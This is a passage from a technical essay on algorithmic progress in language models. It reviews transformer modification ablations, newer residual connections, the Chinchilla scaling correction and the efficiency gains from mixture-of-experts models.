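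That count comes from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese company Tencent that repeated the exercise with newer ideas. The researchers trained a Llama-style baseline with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions (the paper's figure of 20 includes the baseline), all on the same 23 billion tokens and with the same training settings. They compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to see how much scores vary by chance.

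Six changes raised the score by more than chance variation would suggest, six lowered it and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons, some will look significant by luck. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained:

- **Softpick**, which gives zero weight to any token that would receive less than an equal share of attention, added 0.9 percentage points to a baseline of 48.3%.
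- **HybridNorm**, which normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward layer, added 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, it failed to train in all three attempts.

The success rate was about five in 40 in 2021 and two in 19 in 2026. On this crude comparison, published ideas have not become less likely to work. But the two studies chose their ideas differently and used different thresholds, and neither recorded how much effort the ideas took.

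The results at 3 billion parameters are also more favourable than the title of the Tencent paper suggests. All seven promising versions that finished training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two that had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. The top three all included QK-norm, which is fairly good evidence that QK-norm helps. The researchers trained only one 3-billion-parameter baseline, and if that run was unlucky, all seven versions would look better than they are. Still, the smallest improvement is more than four times the standard deviation they measured at 1.2 billion parameters. Several small gains may well be real, and the smaller test may have been too noisy to confirm them.

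Rankings also changed with scale. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while QK-norm combined with GEGLU (a close relative of SwiGLU) rose from seventh to first. A lab that tests ideas only on small models could easily pick the wrong ones.

Choosing by loss is risky too. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2023) compared how ten families of architectures scale from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. According to the Tencent researchers, it found a systematic gap between a model's loss and its performance on tasks. In their own experiments, replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Gundlach and colleagues judged their ablations by loss alone, so they could have overestimated or underestimated how much each change affects performance on tasks.

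### Newer residual connections

Normalizing before each layer created a problem of its own. Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, which grows with depth, so later layers must produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team replaces the plain sum with a weighted one. The input to layer l becomes

h_l = Σ α_(i→l) · v_i

where v_i is the output of an earlier layer i, or the token's embedding for i = 0. The weights α add up to one. The model computes them with a softmax, by comparing a learned vector for layer l with each normalized v_i. A cheaper version groups the layers into about eight blocks and chooses among the blocks.

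Moonshot trained models with 194 million to 528 million active parameters and fitted curves to the results. At about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the block version reached a loss of 1.692, against 1.714 for the baseline, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25×. After accounting for the roughly 4% training overhead that Raschka reports for Kimi K3, the net gain is 1.2×. Moonshot chose the training settings to suit the baseline, so the comparison is conservative in that respect. In a separate test of 25 model shapes with the same compute, the loss was lower than the baseline's for every shape.

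DeepSeek worked on hyper-connections, an earlier idea that replaces the single running sum with several parallel streams:

x_(l+1) = H_res · x_l + H_postᵀ · F(H_pre · x_l)

The learned matrices H control how the streams mix and how each layer reads from and writes to them. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the original version became unstable at 27 billion parameters. Multiplying by H_res at layer after layer amplified signals up to 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 steps. *mHC* therefore requires H_res to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one, so that it can only average the streams. This reduced the peak amplification to about 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary transformer, and training took 6.7% longer. The loss advantage shrank only slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters.

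The two designs seem to capture much the same gain. In Moonshot's largest scaling test, a version of DeepSeek's method reached a loss of 1.694 and the block version of attention residuals reached 1.693. They are probably substitutes, so listing both would count one improvement twice. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes having each layer choose among the separate outputs of earlier layers instead of their running sums, though Moonshot's formula for the full version of attention residuals already uses separate outputs.

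Other developers have adopted both approaches. *Motif 3* (2026) uses four streams with a further adjustment against extreme values. The Russian company Yandex reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 billion to 15 billion parameters. Yandex also trained a larger model on 2 trillion tokens with and without all its architectural changes, including a new attention layer. The changes raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 points.

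Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention residuals raised the loss by 13% and lowered accuracy by 6 points, while hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points and then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Small scale probably doesn't explain the first result, because Moonshot found gains with far fewer active parameters. Implementation is a more likely explanation, because the results of such studies depend partly on how hard an idea is to reimplement. Moonshot warns that the learned vectors must start at zero to avoid unstable training, and the Tencent team acknowledges that its codebase could not reproduce the full mixing in hyper-connections.

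At 1.25×, attention residuals give about the same gain as SwiGLU or rotary embeddings, so on this evidence the best new refinements are not obviously smaller than those of 2020 and 2021. The effort behind them does seem larger. Shazeer wrote the SwiGLU paper alone. The DeepSeek paper has 20 authors and *Attention Residuals* has more than 30, and both teams also had to redesign how their chips exchange data. Author counts are a poor measure of effort, and large companies now credit people generously. But fishing-out would produce this pattern of similar gains for more work.

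### Stability at large scale

Patel and Han object that comparisons between small models that never fail during training cannot show the value of refinements that keep large models from failing. This objection applies to all these measurements, including their own 3.7× for the whole model recipe. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training noticeably more reliable.

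HybridNorm trained well at 1.2 billion parameters but broke down at 3 billion, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Its weakness was that it normalized after the feed-forward layer, which is the older placement. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.87× from moving the normalization, but in the larger Tencent model the placement determined whether the training run finished at all. A compute-equivalent gain cannot measure this difference, because no amount of compute lets the failed method catch up.

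The value of stability is still limited, because developers usually have other ways to achieve it. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, and they concede that the models that failed might have trained successfully with different ones. A refinement's benefit is therefore what it saves compared with the next-best remedy, which might be a lower learning rate and slower training.

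Yandex's experience gives an idea of the size of these gains. Its large model suffered a sudden jump in loss that its smaller models had not shown. Changing how the model assigns tokens to experts did not fix the problem, and a version of SwiGLU with capped values made benchmark scores worse. Adding a gate to the normalization worked in combination with attention residuals, but slowed training by about 5%. The engineers finally added a small penalty on large outputs, which solved the problem with no measurable downside and saved about 5% of training time compared with the gated normalization.

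If problems like this become more common as models grow, laboratories will need more research just to train them successfully. Estimates based on loss will count this research as effort but show little or no gain from it, so the returns to research will appear to fall even if new ideas are as easy to find as before.

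## The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The Chinchilla correction changed the rule for splitting compute between parameters and training tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from this change at 3.7× by 2023.

### Two rules for splitting compute

Training compute is C = 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the parameters N must halve the training tokens D. The loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a model that is too small cannot make full use of the text and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. Developers have to estimate that size before a large training run, since the run is too expensive to repeat.

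*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* proposed the first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and training data in 2020. For a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, large models grew mainly in size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

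Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached a different answer. Their third and most explicit method fitted the loss formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The exponents α and β are the ones written n and d earlier, and this β has nothing to do with the β of the idea production equation. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so that

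N ∝ C^(β/(α + β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. The three methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

The researchers then tested the result by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, which may explain part of the improvement.

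### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on the learning-rate schedule, which in the earlier study did not match the length of each run. Two later papers found other causes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the 2020 study's omission of embeddings from its parameter counts. Embeddings make up a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 20 million parameters. Omitting them therefore understates the size of small models far more than that of large ones, which makes the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula as true and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study without counting the embeddings, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted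 all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from the older set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Their starting point corresponds to the 2020 study's raw exponent of 0.88, before its adjustment for batch size brought it to 0.73. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

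| Set-up | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and optimizer, with no decay | 0.50 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the best run should have ended before the warmup did. Small models therefore needed extra text to finish warmup, which made small, long-trained models look best at low budgets and exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute. The decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

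The Chinchilla paper also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the loss formula to 240 data points recovered from one of its figures. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to spoil the fit. One confidence interval was so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team had used 20 to train the model itself. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with the paper's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the method under perturbations and confirmed the original guidance.

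### How large the gain is

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is true and that a developer splits compute by the 2020 rule. They use the rounded constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With the best split, the compute needed to reach a loss L is then

C_best(L) = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.512

The gain is the compute the developer used divided by C_best, the least compute that could have reached the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion training tokens, and its loss is 0.526 above the floor. The best split between parameters and tokens would have reached that loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is 3.7×, which matches the published figure.

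At 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule would give 6.4 trillion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and the same calculation gives a gain of 46×. The paper's simplified power law for large budgets gives only about 31×, so the full formula is safer to use. The gain is 1× at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the two rules agree, and rises on either side of that point.

These figures depend heavily on the constants. The rounded constants imply about 64 tokens per parameter at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, well above the roughly 20 that developers know as the Chinchilla rule. The table repeats the calculation with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and adds GPT-3 and Gopher at their actual sizes and token counts.

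| Case | Compute (FLOP) | Gain, rounded constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 2020 rule | 3.15 × 10²³ | 11× | 5.4× |
| GPT-3 as trained | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.0× | 1.6× |
| Gopher as trained | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| 2020 rule | 10²⁵ | 46× | 17× |

The refitted constants describe the data better and imply the ratio that people used, so 2.4× is probably a better estimate than 3.7×. Using 2.4× would lower the estimated yearly gain after the transformer from 1.46× to about 1.35×.

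The rows for GPT-3 and Gopher suggest that developers never followed the 2020 rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the rule would have produced a model of about 510 billion parameters, nearly three times GPT-3's size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which scaling recipe many historical models used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the new rule cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of 2 to 4, which agrees with the figures for Gopher. The 46× figure is hypothetical because it assumes that developers would have kept following the 2020 rule for years, training models on ever fewer tokens per parameter, without noticing the problem, which is very unlikely.

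### Counting a one-off correction

The switch to Chinchilla scaling is a one-off gain from correcting a mistake. Once a developer splits compute correctly, the split can't be improved further, whereas it may always be possible to find a better optimizer. The measured gain still grows with compute, because the Kaplan rule gets worse as models grow. With the refitted constants, the gain rises roughly sevenfold between 1.3 × 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, without any further research.

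The correction can inflate the apparent rate of invention, because part of the progress measured in 2022 only recovered efficiency that the field had lost by adopting a poor rule in 2020. The rule wasted little compute at the scale of the models it was derived from, but the waste grew as developers applied it to much larger compute budgets. This is partly why the correction saved so much compute.

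One could reply that research in any field involves finding mistakes, and that this one was hard to see without larger experiments. Most of the models Hoffmann and colleagues analysed had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. Gundlach and colleagues make the related point that innovations whose gains grow with scale may look too modest in small tests for anyone to pursue. If corrections like this one keep turning up as experiments grow, they are a regular part of progress and belong in any estimate of the returns to research.

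In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* warned that its own trends contradicted each other at large scale. Its rule for allocating compute increased the amount of training text so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much text could support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, a range that includes Chinchilla's budget of 5.8 × 10²³. It conjectured that the crossing point might mark the best performance transformers could reach, but the problem was the rule itself.

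The correction also did not strictly require large models. Porian and colleagues recovered the right exponent with models no larger than 901 million parameters, in experiments about as large as those of the 2020 study, though they already knew which answer to look for. One set of scaling runs and the search for good settings together used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for Chinchilla. They also point out that all the errors they found fade with scale, because the output layer becomes negligible, any fixed warmup becomes short enough, and tuning matters less. Larger experiments can therefore lead to the right rule even if nobody has worked out what was wrong with the smaller ones, as happened here, which is a reason to include experimental compute in any measure of research effort.

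It seems fair to count the correction as research output once, at the 2× to 4× compute saving it gave the largest models when it appeared. The saving grew later because compute budgets grew. The correction is ambiguous evidence about fishing-out, since a few hundred training runs produced a large saving five years after the transformer, but nobody can make the same saving again.

### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

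Developers have since deliberately moved away from 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing the training loss on a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the resulting practice, known as overtraining, of training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

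Under the refitted formula, the best model for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP has about 10 billion parameters. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 100 per parameter. Training it takes 26% more compute, but using it takes half as much compute per token, so the smaller model requires less compute in total once it has processed roughly 330 billion tokens in use. A model a quarter of the best size would need about 4.5 times as much training compute as the 10-billion-parameter model to reach the same loss.

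Overtraining makes a developer look less efficient by the measure used so far, because reaching the same loss takes more training compute. The developer's total costs may still fall, so estimates based on training compute alone will miss some of the progress since 2022, or even count it as a decline in efficiency.

### Possible further corrections

The Chinchilla formula may itself be wrong in a way that matters at large scale. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, so the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model sees. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that the two do interact. They propose

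L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula, but their fits gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, the new formula cut the average error for much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other set, it cut the error only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

On one dataset, the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter differ about tenfold at ten times the compute of the largest runs, and about a hundredfold at the scale of the largest current models. The loss changes slowly near the best ratio, so the wasted compute is small relative to the error. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a ratio that is off by a factor of 10 multiplies the compute needed by about 1.6, and a factor of 100 multiplies it by about 5.5. These figures are rough because the new work disputes that formula.

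It is also unclear whether developers should use more or fewer tokens per parameter. As compute increased, the best ratio fell on one of the two datasets and rose on the other. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was close to 1 and the new formula predicted no better than the old one. Laboratories may already have found the right ratio for their own data. But if they only extrapolate from small runs with the same ratio, as Videau and colleagues say is common, they could predict a large run's loss accurately without learning that another ratio would have given a lower loss.

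A developer who runs short of new text needs a different rule, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla rule to runs that never repeated a text. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 21 trillion tokens to train a dense model with a trillion parameters. Repeating text can make up only part of a shortfall, since *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites evidence that repetition helps much less after about four passes through the data.

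For mixture-of-experts models, it is not obvious whether to count active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, but only about 21 per total parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that an early scaling study of such models might have underestimated their benefits because it used a fixed number of training tokens, as the 2020 study had.

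## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token, so developers can make the model larger without a matching rise in training compute. Estimates of the gain in training efficiency range from 2× to more than 20×. No other change to the transformer since 2017 has produced estimates that high, so the amount of architectural progress since then depends heavily on the true size of the MoE gain.

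### How the router works

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with a set of experts, which are small networks of the same shape with different parameters. A small matrix W, called the router, decides which of them process a token with vector x:

1. The model multiplies x by W, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: p(x) = softmax(Wx).
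3. The model keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the others.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs by weight: y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x).

Suppose there are four experts with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The output is 0.5·E₁(x) + 0.3·E₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. Each expert is either used or not, but the weights change smoothly, so ordinary training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model.

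*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a pilot model from the Chinese company Ant Group that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token. Each of its MoE layers has 384 experts, of which each token uses 12, and one further expert that every token uses. Each expert has about 2.36 million parameters, so the layer stores about 908 million (385 × 2.36 million) and a token uses about 31 million (13 × 2.36 million). Training the model on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, and a dense model of the same total size would need about 20 times as much.

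### Load balancing

Without some correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on learns faster, so the router chooses it even more often, and the other experts barely train. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues measured the effect in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), using a model with 256 experts. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 39.8. With balancing, these fell to 1.14 times and 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, so having 224 more experts gave the unbalanced model almost no benefit.

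Imbalance also wastes hardware. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and the whole layer has to wait for the chip with the most work. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave each expert a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process at most 20 tokens. If the router sends 30 tokens to one expert, ten of them skip the layer and pass unchanged through the residual connection. A larger capacity factor reduces the number of dropped tokens but wastes more memory and computation.

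To even out the loads, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α · n · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With 64 experts, perfectly even routing gives a penalty of 0.01, while sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 0.64. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the router's weights for the busiest experts.

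The penalty can also make the model worse, because the best expert for a token may already be overloaded. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts only a weak penalty on individual experts, to prevent collapse, and a stronger one on the total load of each device. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, largely replaced the penalties with a feedback rule. The model adds a bias to each expert's score when picking the top k experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the bias goes down slightly for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

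### From LSTMs to fine-grained experts

Mixtures of experts are much older than transformers. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites a 1991 paper on them by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In January 2017, a few months before the transformer appeared, Shazeer and colleagues put a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. One of these models, with 4.3 billion parameters, beat the best published result on a standard news dataset for the same number of passes through the data, using 6% as many operations per word. On a larger dataset, adding experts at nearly constant compute improved the results up to 65,536 experts, but they were slightly worse at 131,072.

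The Switch Transformer simplified the design by sending each token to only one expert. Earlier researchers had assumed that a router had to compare at least two experts to learn. Training failed when the whole model used low-precision numbers, but computing just the router at higher precision solved the problem with almost no loss of speed.

With 64 experts, the Switch Transformer reached the quality of T5-Base, a dense model with the same compute per token, in a seventh of the time. The speedup was only 2.5× over T5-Large, a dense model that uses 3.5 times as much compute per token. T5-Base is a weak baseline because such a small model improves very slowly late in a long training run, and a developer with that much compute would train a larger one. Adding experts also had diminishing returns. Going from 1.1 billion to 2 billion total parameters at equal compute per token lowered the loss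 by 0.031, but going from 7.4 billion to 14.7 billion lowered it by only 0.005.

One of the two changes *DeepSeekMoE* introduced was fine-grained experts. It splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, which keeps total parameters and compute the same. With 16 experts and two active, a token has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight active, and about 4.4 billion combinations. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a simple example of why this helps. Covering every combination of three topics and three languages takes nine experts if each token goes to one expert, but only six if each token can use one topic expert and one language expert.

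The other change was to add shared experts, which process every token. They can learn patterns that are useful everywhere, so the remaining experts don't each have to learn them. After training on the same text, DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5×. A preliminary model with 145 billion parameters matched a dense one with 67 billion using 28.5% of the compute, a gain of 3.5×.

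Models have since become much sparser. The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used about 17% of its parameters for each token. The share fell to 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 3.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yandex's AliceAI model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, or 4%. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same architecture as Kimi K3, so it is no sparser.

### Why estimates range from 2× to 20×

Gundlach and colleagues take an upper limit of 2× for the gain from MoE models from the literature, but the studies behind it measure different things. The one that found slightly less than 2× trained image models. Another reported larger gains but did not compare models at equal compute. A third, *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li et al., 2025), gave the MoE and dense models the same total number of parameters, which removes the main advantage of an MoE model.

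Tian and colleagues measured the gain over dense models directly. They trained more than 300 models, tuning the settings for MoE and dense models separately, and found that the gain depends on three things: the share of experts that are active (A), the training compute (C) and the granularity (G). They define granularity as twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. With their fitted constants, the law is approximately

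gain = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.0761·log₁₀C − 0.117·log₂G + 0.0167·(log₂G)²)

The paper does not state the bases of the logarithms, but these reproduce its published results. The table applies the law to three designs.

| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of experts active, G = 2 | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.1× |
| 7.8% active, G = 2 | 1.8× | 2.5× | 3.6× |
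| 3.1% active, G = 12 | 2.9× | 4.6× | 7.2× |

The last entry corresponds to the paper's headline figure of more than 7×. The design with 25% of experts active is closer to the MoE models of 2023, such as Mixtral, which used two of its eight experts for each token. The 2× that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023 is therefore plausible for that year's designs, though too low for current ones.

The experiments behind the law stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 7× figure is an extrapolation. To test it, the researchers trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, and the final losses differed by only about 0.01. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a range of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but individual results varied widely, and the dense model led by 12 points on BBH, a set of difficult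 reasoning tasks. Both models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio, so the test supports the 7× figure for overtrained models.

The highest estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They added granularity to the Chinchilla formula and fitted separate equations for the two kinds of model:

- MoE: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147
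- Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The MoE models store 64 times as many expert parameters as they use for each token. At 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best MoE model has about a billion active parameters, trains on 29 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.49. According to the dense equation, a dense model would need about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss. The gain is about 19×, close to the published 20×. If each expert were as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer (G = 1), the gain would be about 9×, so fine-grained experts roughly double it.

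Tian and colleagues suggest three reasons why their figures are lower: Krajewski and colleagues started from a sparser design, defined granularity so that the same experts get a G twice as high, and used the same training settings in all experiments. The first two explain little of the difference, because putting the sparser design and its granularity into Tian and colleagues' law raises the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP only from 4.6× to about 5.5×.

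The training settings are a better candidate, because settings that suit MoE models may not suit dense ones. The fitted curve for dense models is so shallow that if better settings had lowered their loss above the floor by 10%, the estimated gain would have fallen by a factor of about 5.3, enough to explain the whole difference between the two studies. Extrapolation may add to the error, because the MoE models had fewer than 100 million active parameters and used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the comparison requires a dense model trained with about 50 times as much compute. The paper also predicts a gain of more than 40× at 10²⁵ FLOP, but its rounded coefficients give only about 26×.

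In 2022, Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that dense models would eventually overtake MoE models as both grew. They trained all their models on the same 130 billion tokens. MoE models need more text than dense ones to do well, so a fixed amount of text puts large MoE models at a disadvantage. Both Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE models grows with compute when the amount of text grows too.

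These results are hard to compare because the studies vary different things. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, data and granularity. Forethought compares the 2×, 7× and 20× estimates and argues that the gain is probably larger than 2× and depends strongly on scale. That seems right, although the studies disagree on how fast the gain grows with scale. For the sparsest design in the table, it grows roughly as C^0.10, while the figures published by Krajewski and colleagues imply about C^0.06. The 7× estimate has the best support, because the researchers tuned their dense models carefully and then tested the prediction on a larger pair.

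### Memory, communication and text

These estimates count only arithmetic and leave out memory and communication between chips. An MoE model has to keep every expert in memory, since the next token may need any of them. Ling-mini-beta performs like a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters but needs nearly three times as much memory for its parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at one byte per parameter, takes up 1.6 terabytes, although each token uses only about 3% of that. The chips also have to send tokens to one another, because the right expert is often on a different chip.

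These costs were already visible in 2017. The MoE model needed 6% as many operations per word as the dense model it was compared with, but took 13% as much processor time on the same type of chip.

Li and colleagues tested whether an MoE model can beat a dense one when both have the same total parameters and the same training compute. At 2 billion parameters, the best MoE models activated about 20% of their parameters for each token. Each token therefore took less compute, so the MoE model could train on 4.6 times as much text within the same budget. It beat the dense model and came close to a second dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense results gives a compute gain of about 1.4×.

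At 7 billion parameters, the best MoE model outperformed a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Much of this advantage depended on having more unique text. When the researchers gave the MoE model only as much unique text as the dense model and repeated it to use up the compute, it outperformed the dense model on four of the 16. Even in this strictest version of the test, it achieved slightly better validation results than a dense model with equal compute.

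The fairer comparison depends on which resource is scarce. Comparing models with equal total parameters makes sense when a model has to fit on one device. Large developers can spread a model over many chips and process many users' requests together, so the requests share the memory that holds the experts. DeepSeek and Yandex activate 3–4% of parameters, far below the 20% that works best when memory is fixed, which suggests that compute limits them more than memory does. For such developers, a gain measured at equal compute is closer to the real gain, although communication between chips still reduces it and they need enough text to train on.

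### How much of the gain came from new ideas

MoE is the strongest case of sustained architectural progress since 2017. We can use the law of Tian and colleagues to roughly separate the sources of its gain over dense models. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a model that activates 25% of its experts, with granularity G = 2, has a gain of 1.7×. Raising the compute to 10²² FLOP increases the gain to 2.1×. Then activating only 3.1% of the experts increases it to 5.3×, and making the experts finer (G = 12) increases it to 7.2×. Making these changes in a different order would change the size of each step somewhat.

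The largest step comes from using a smaller share of the experts, which Shazeer and colleagues had already done in models with thousands of experts and only four active per word. Later researchers made such models practical in transformers by improving load balancing, numerical stability and communication between chips. Fine-grained experts are more clearly a new invention. They raise the gain by a factor of about 1.4 in this calculation and about 2 under the equations of Krajewski and colleagues, so they match the best refinements of the transformer block.

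The long delay between the 2017 paper and the widespread use of very sparse models probably had several causes. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the design with 25% of experts active gains only 1.4× over a dense model, which communication overhead could easily cancel. The 2022 result that dense models would overtake MoE models may also have discouraged investment. As training compute grew, the idea became more valuable without anyone improving it, and the engineering it required became worthwhile.

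This history is evidence against the simple claim that researchers used up the good ideas soon after 2017, because returning to an old idea still produced a large gain. It is weaker evidence that new ideas have remained easy to find. None of these studies measured the effort behind the improvements, and much of that effort went into making a known design work at scale.

The gains from greater sparsity also seem to have a limit. Tian and colleagues found that loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank to 0.8%, the lowest they tested. At 10²² FLOP and G = 12, their law gives an efficiency gain of about 11× for that share, compared with 7.2× at 3.1%, but the model would need about four times as many experts. Even with an unlimited number of experts, the gain would approach only about 14×. If the law holds, sparsity alone can at most double the efficiency of current designs at that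 budget.

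## Attention and inference efficiency

Developers pay both to train a model and to run it afterward, which is called inference. For long texts, much of the cost of inference comes from attention. Savings on attention have been much larger than any measured gain from refining the transformer block. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, stores 437 times less data per token of text than the company's first model. Estimates of progress based on training compute omit nearly all of these savings, so the amount of progress since 2017 depends partly on whether they are counted.

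### The two costs of attention

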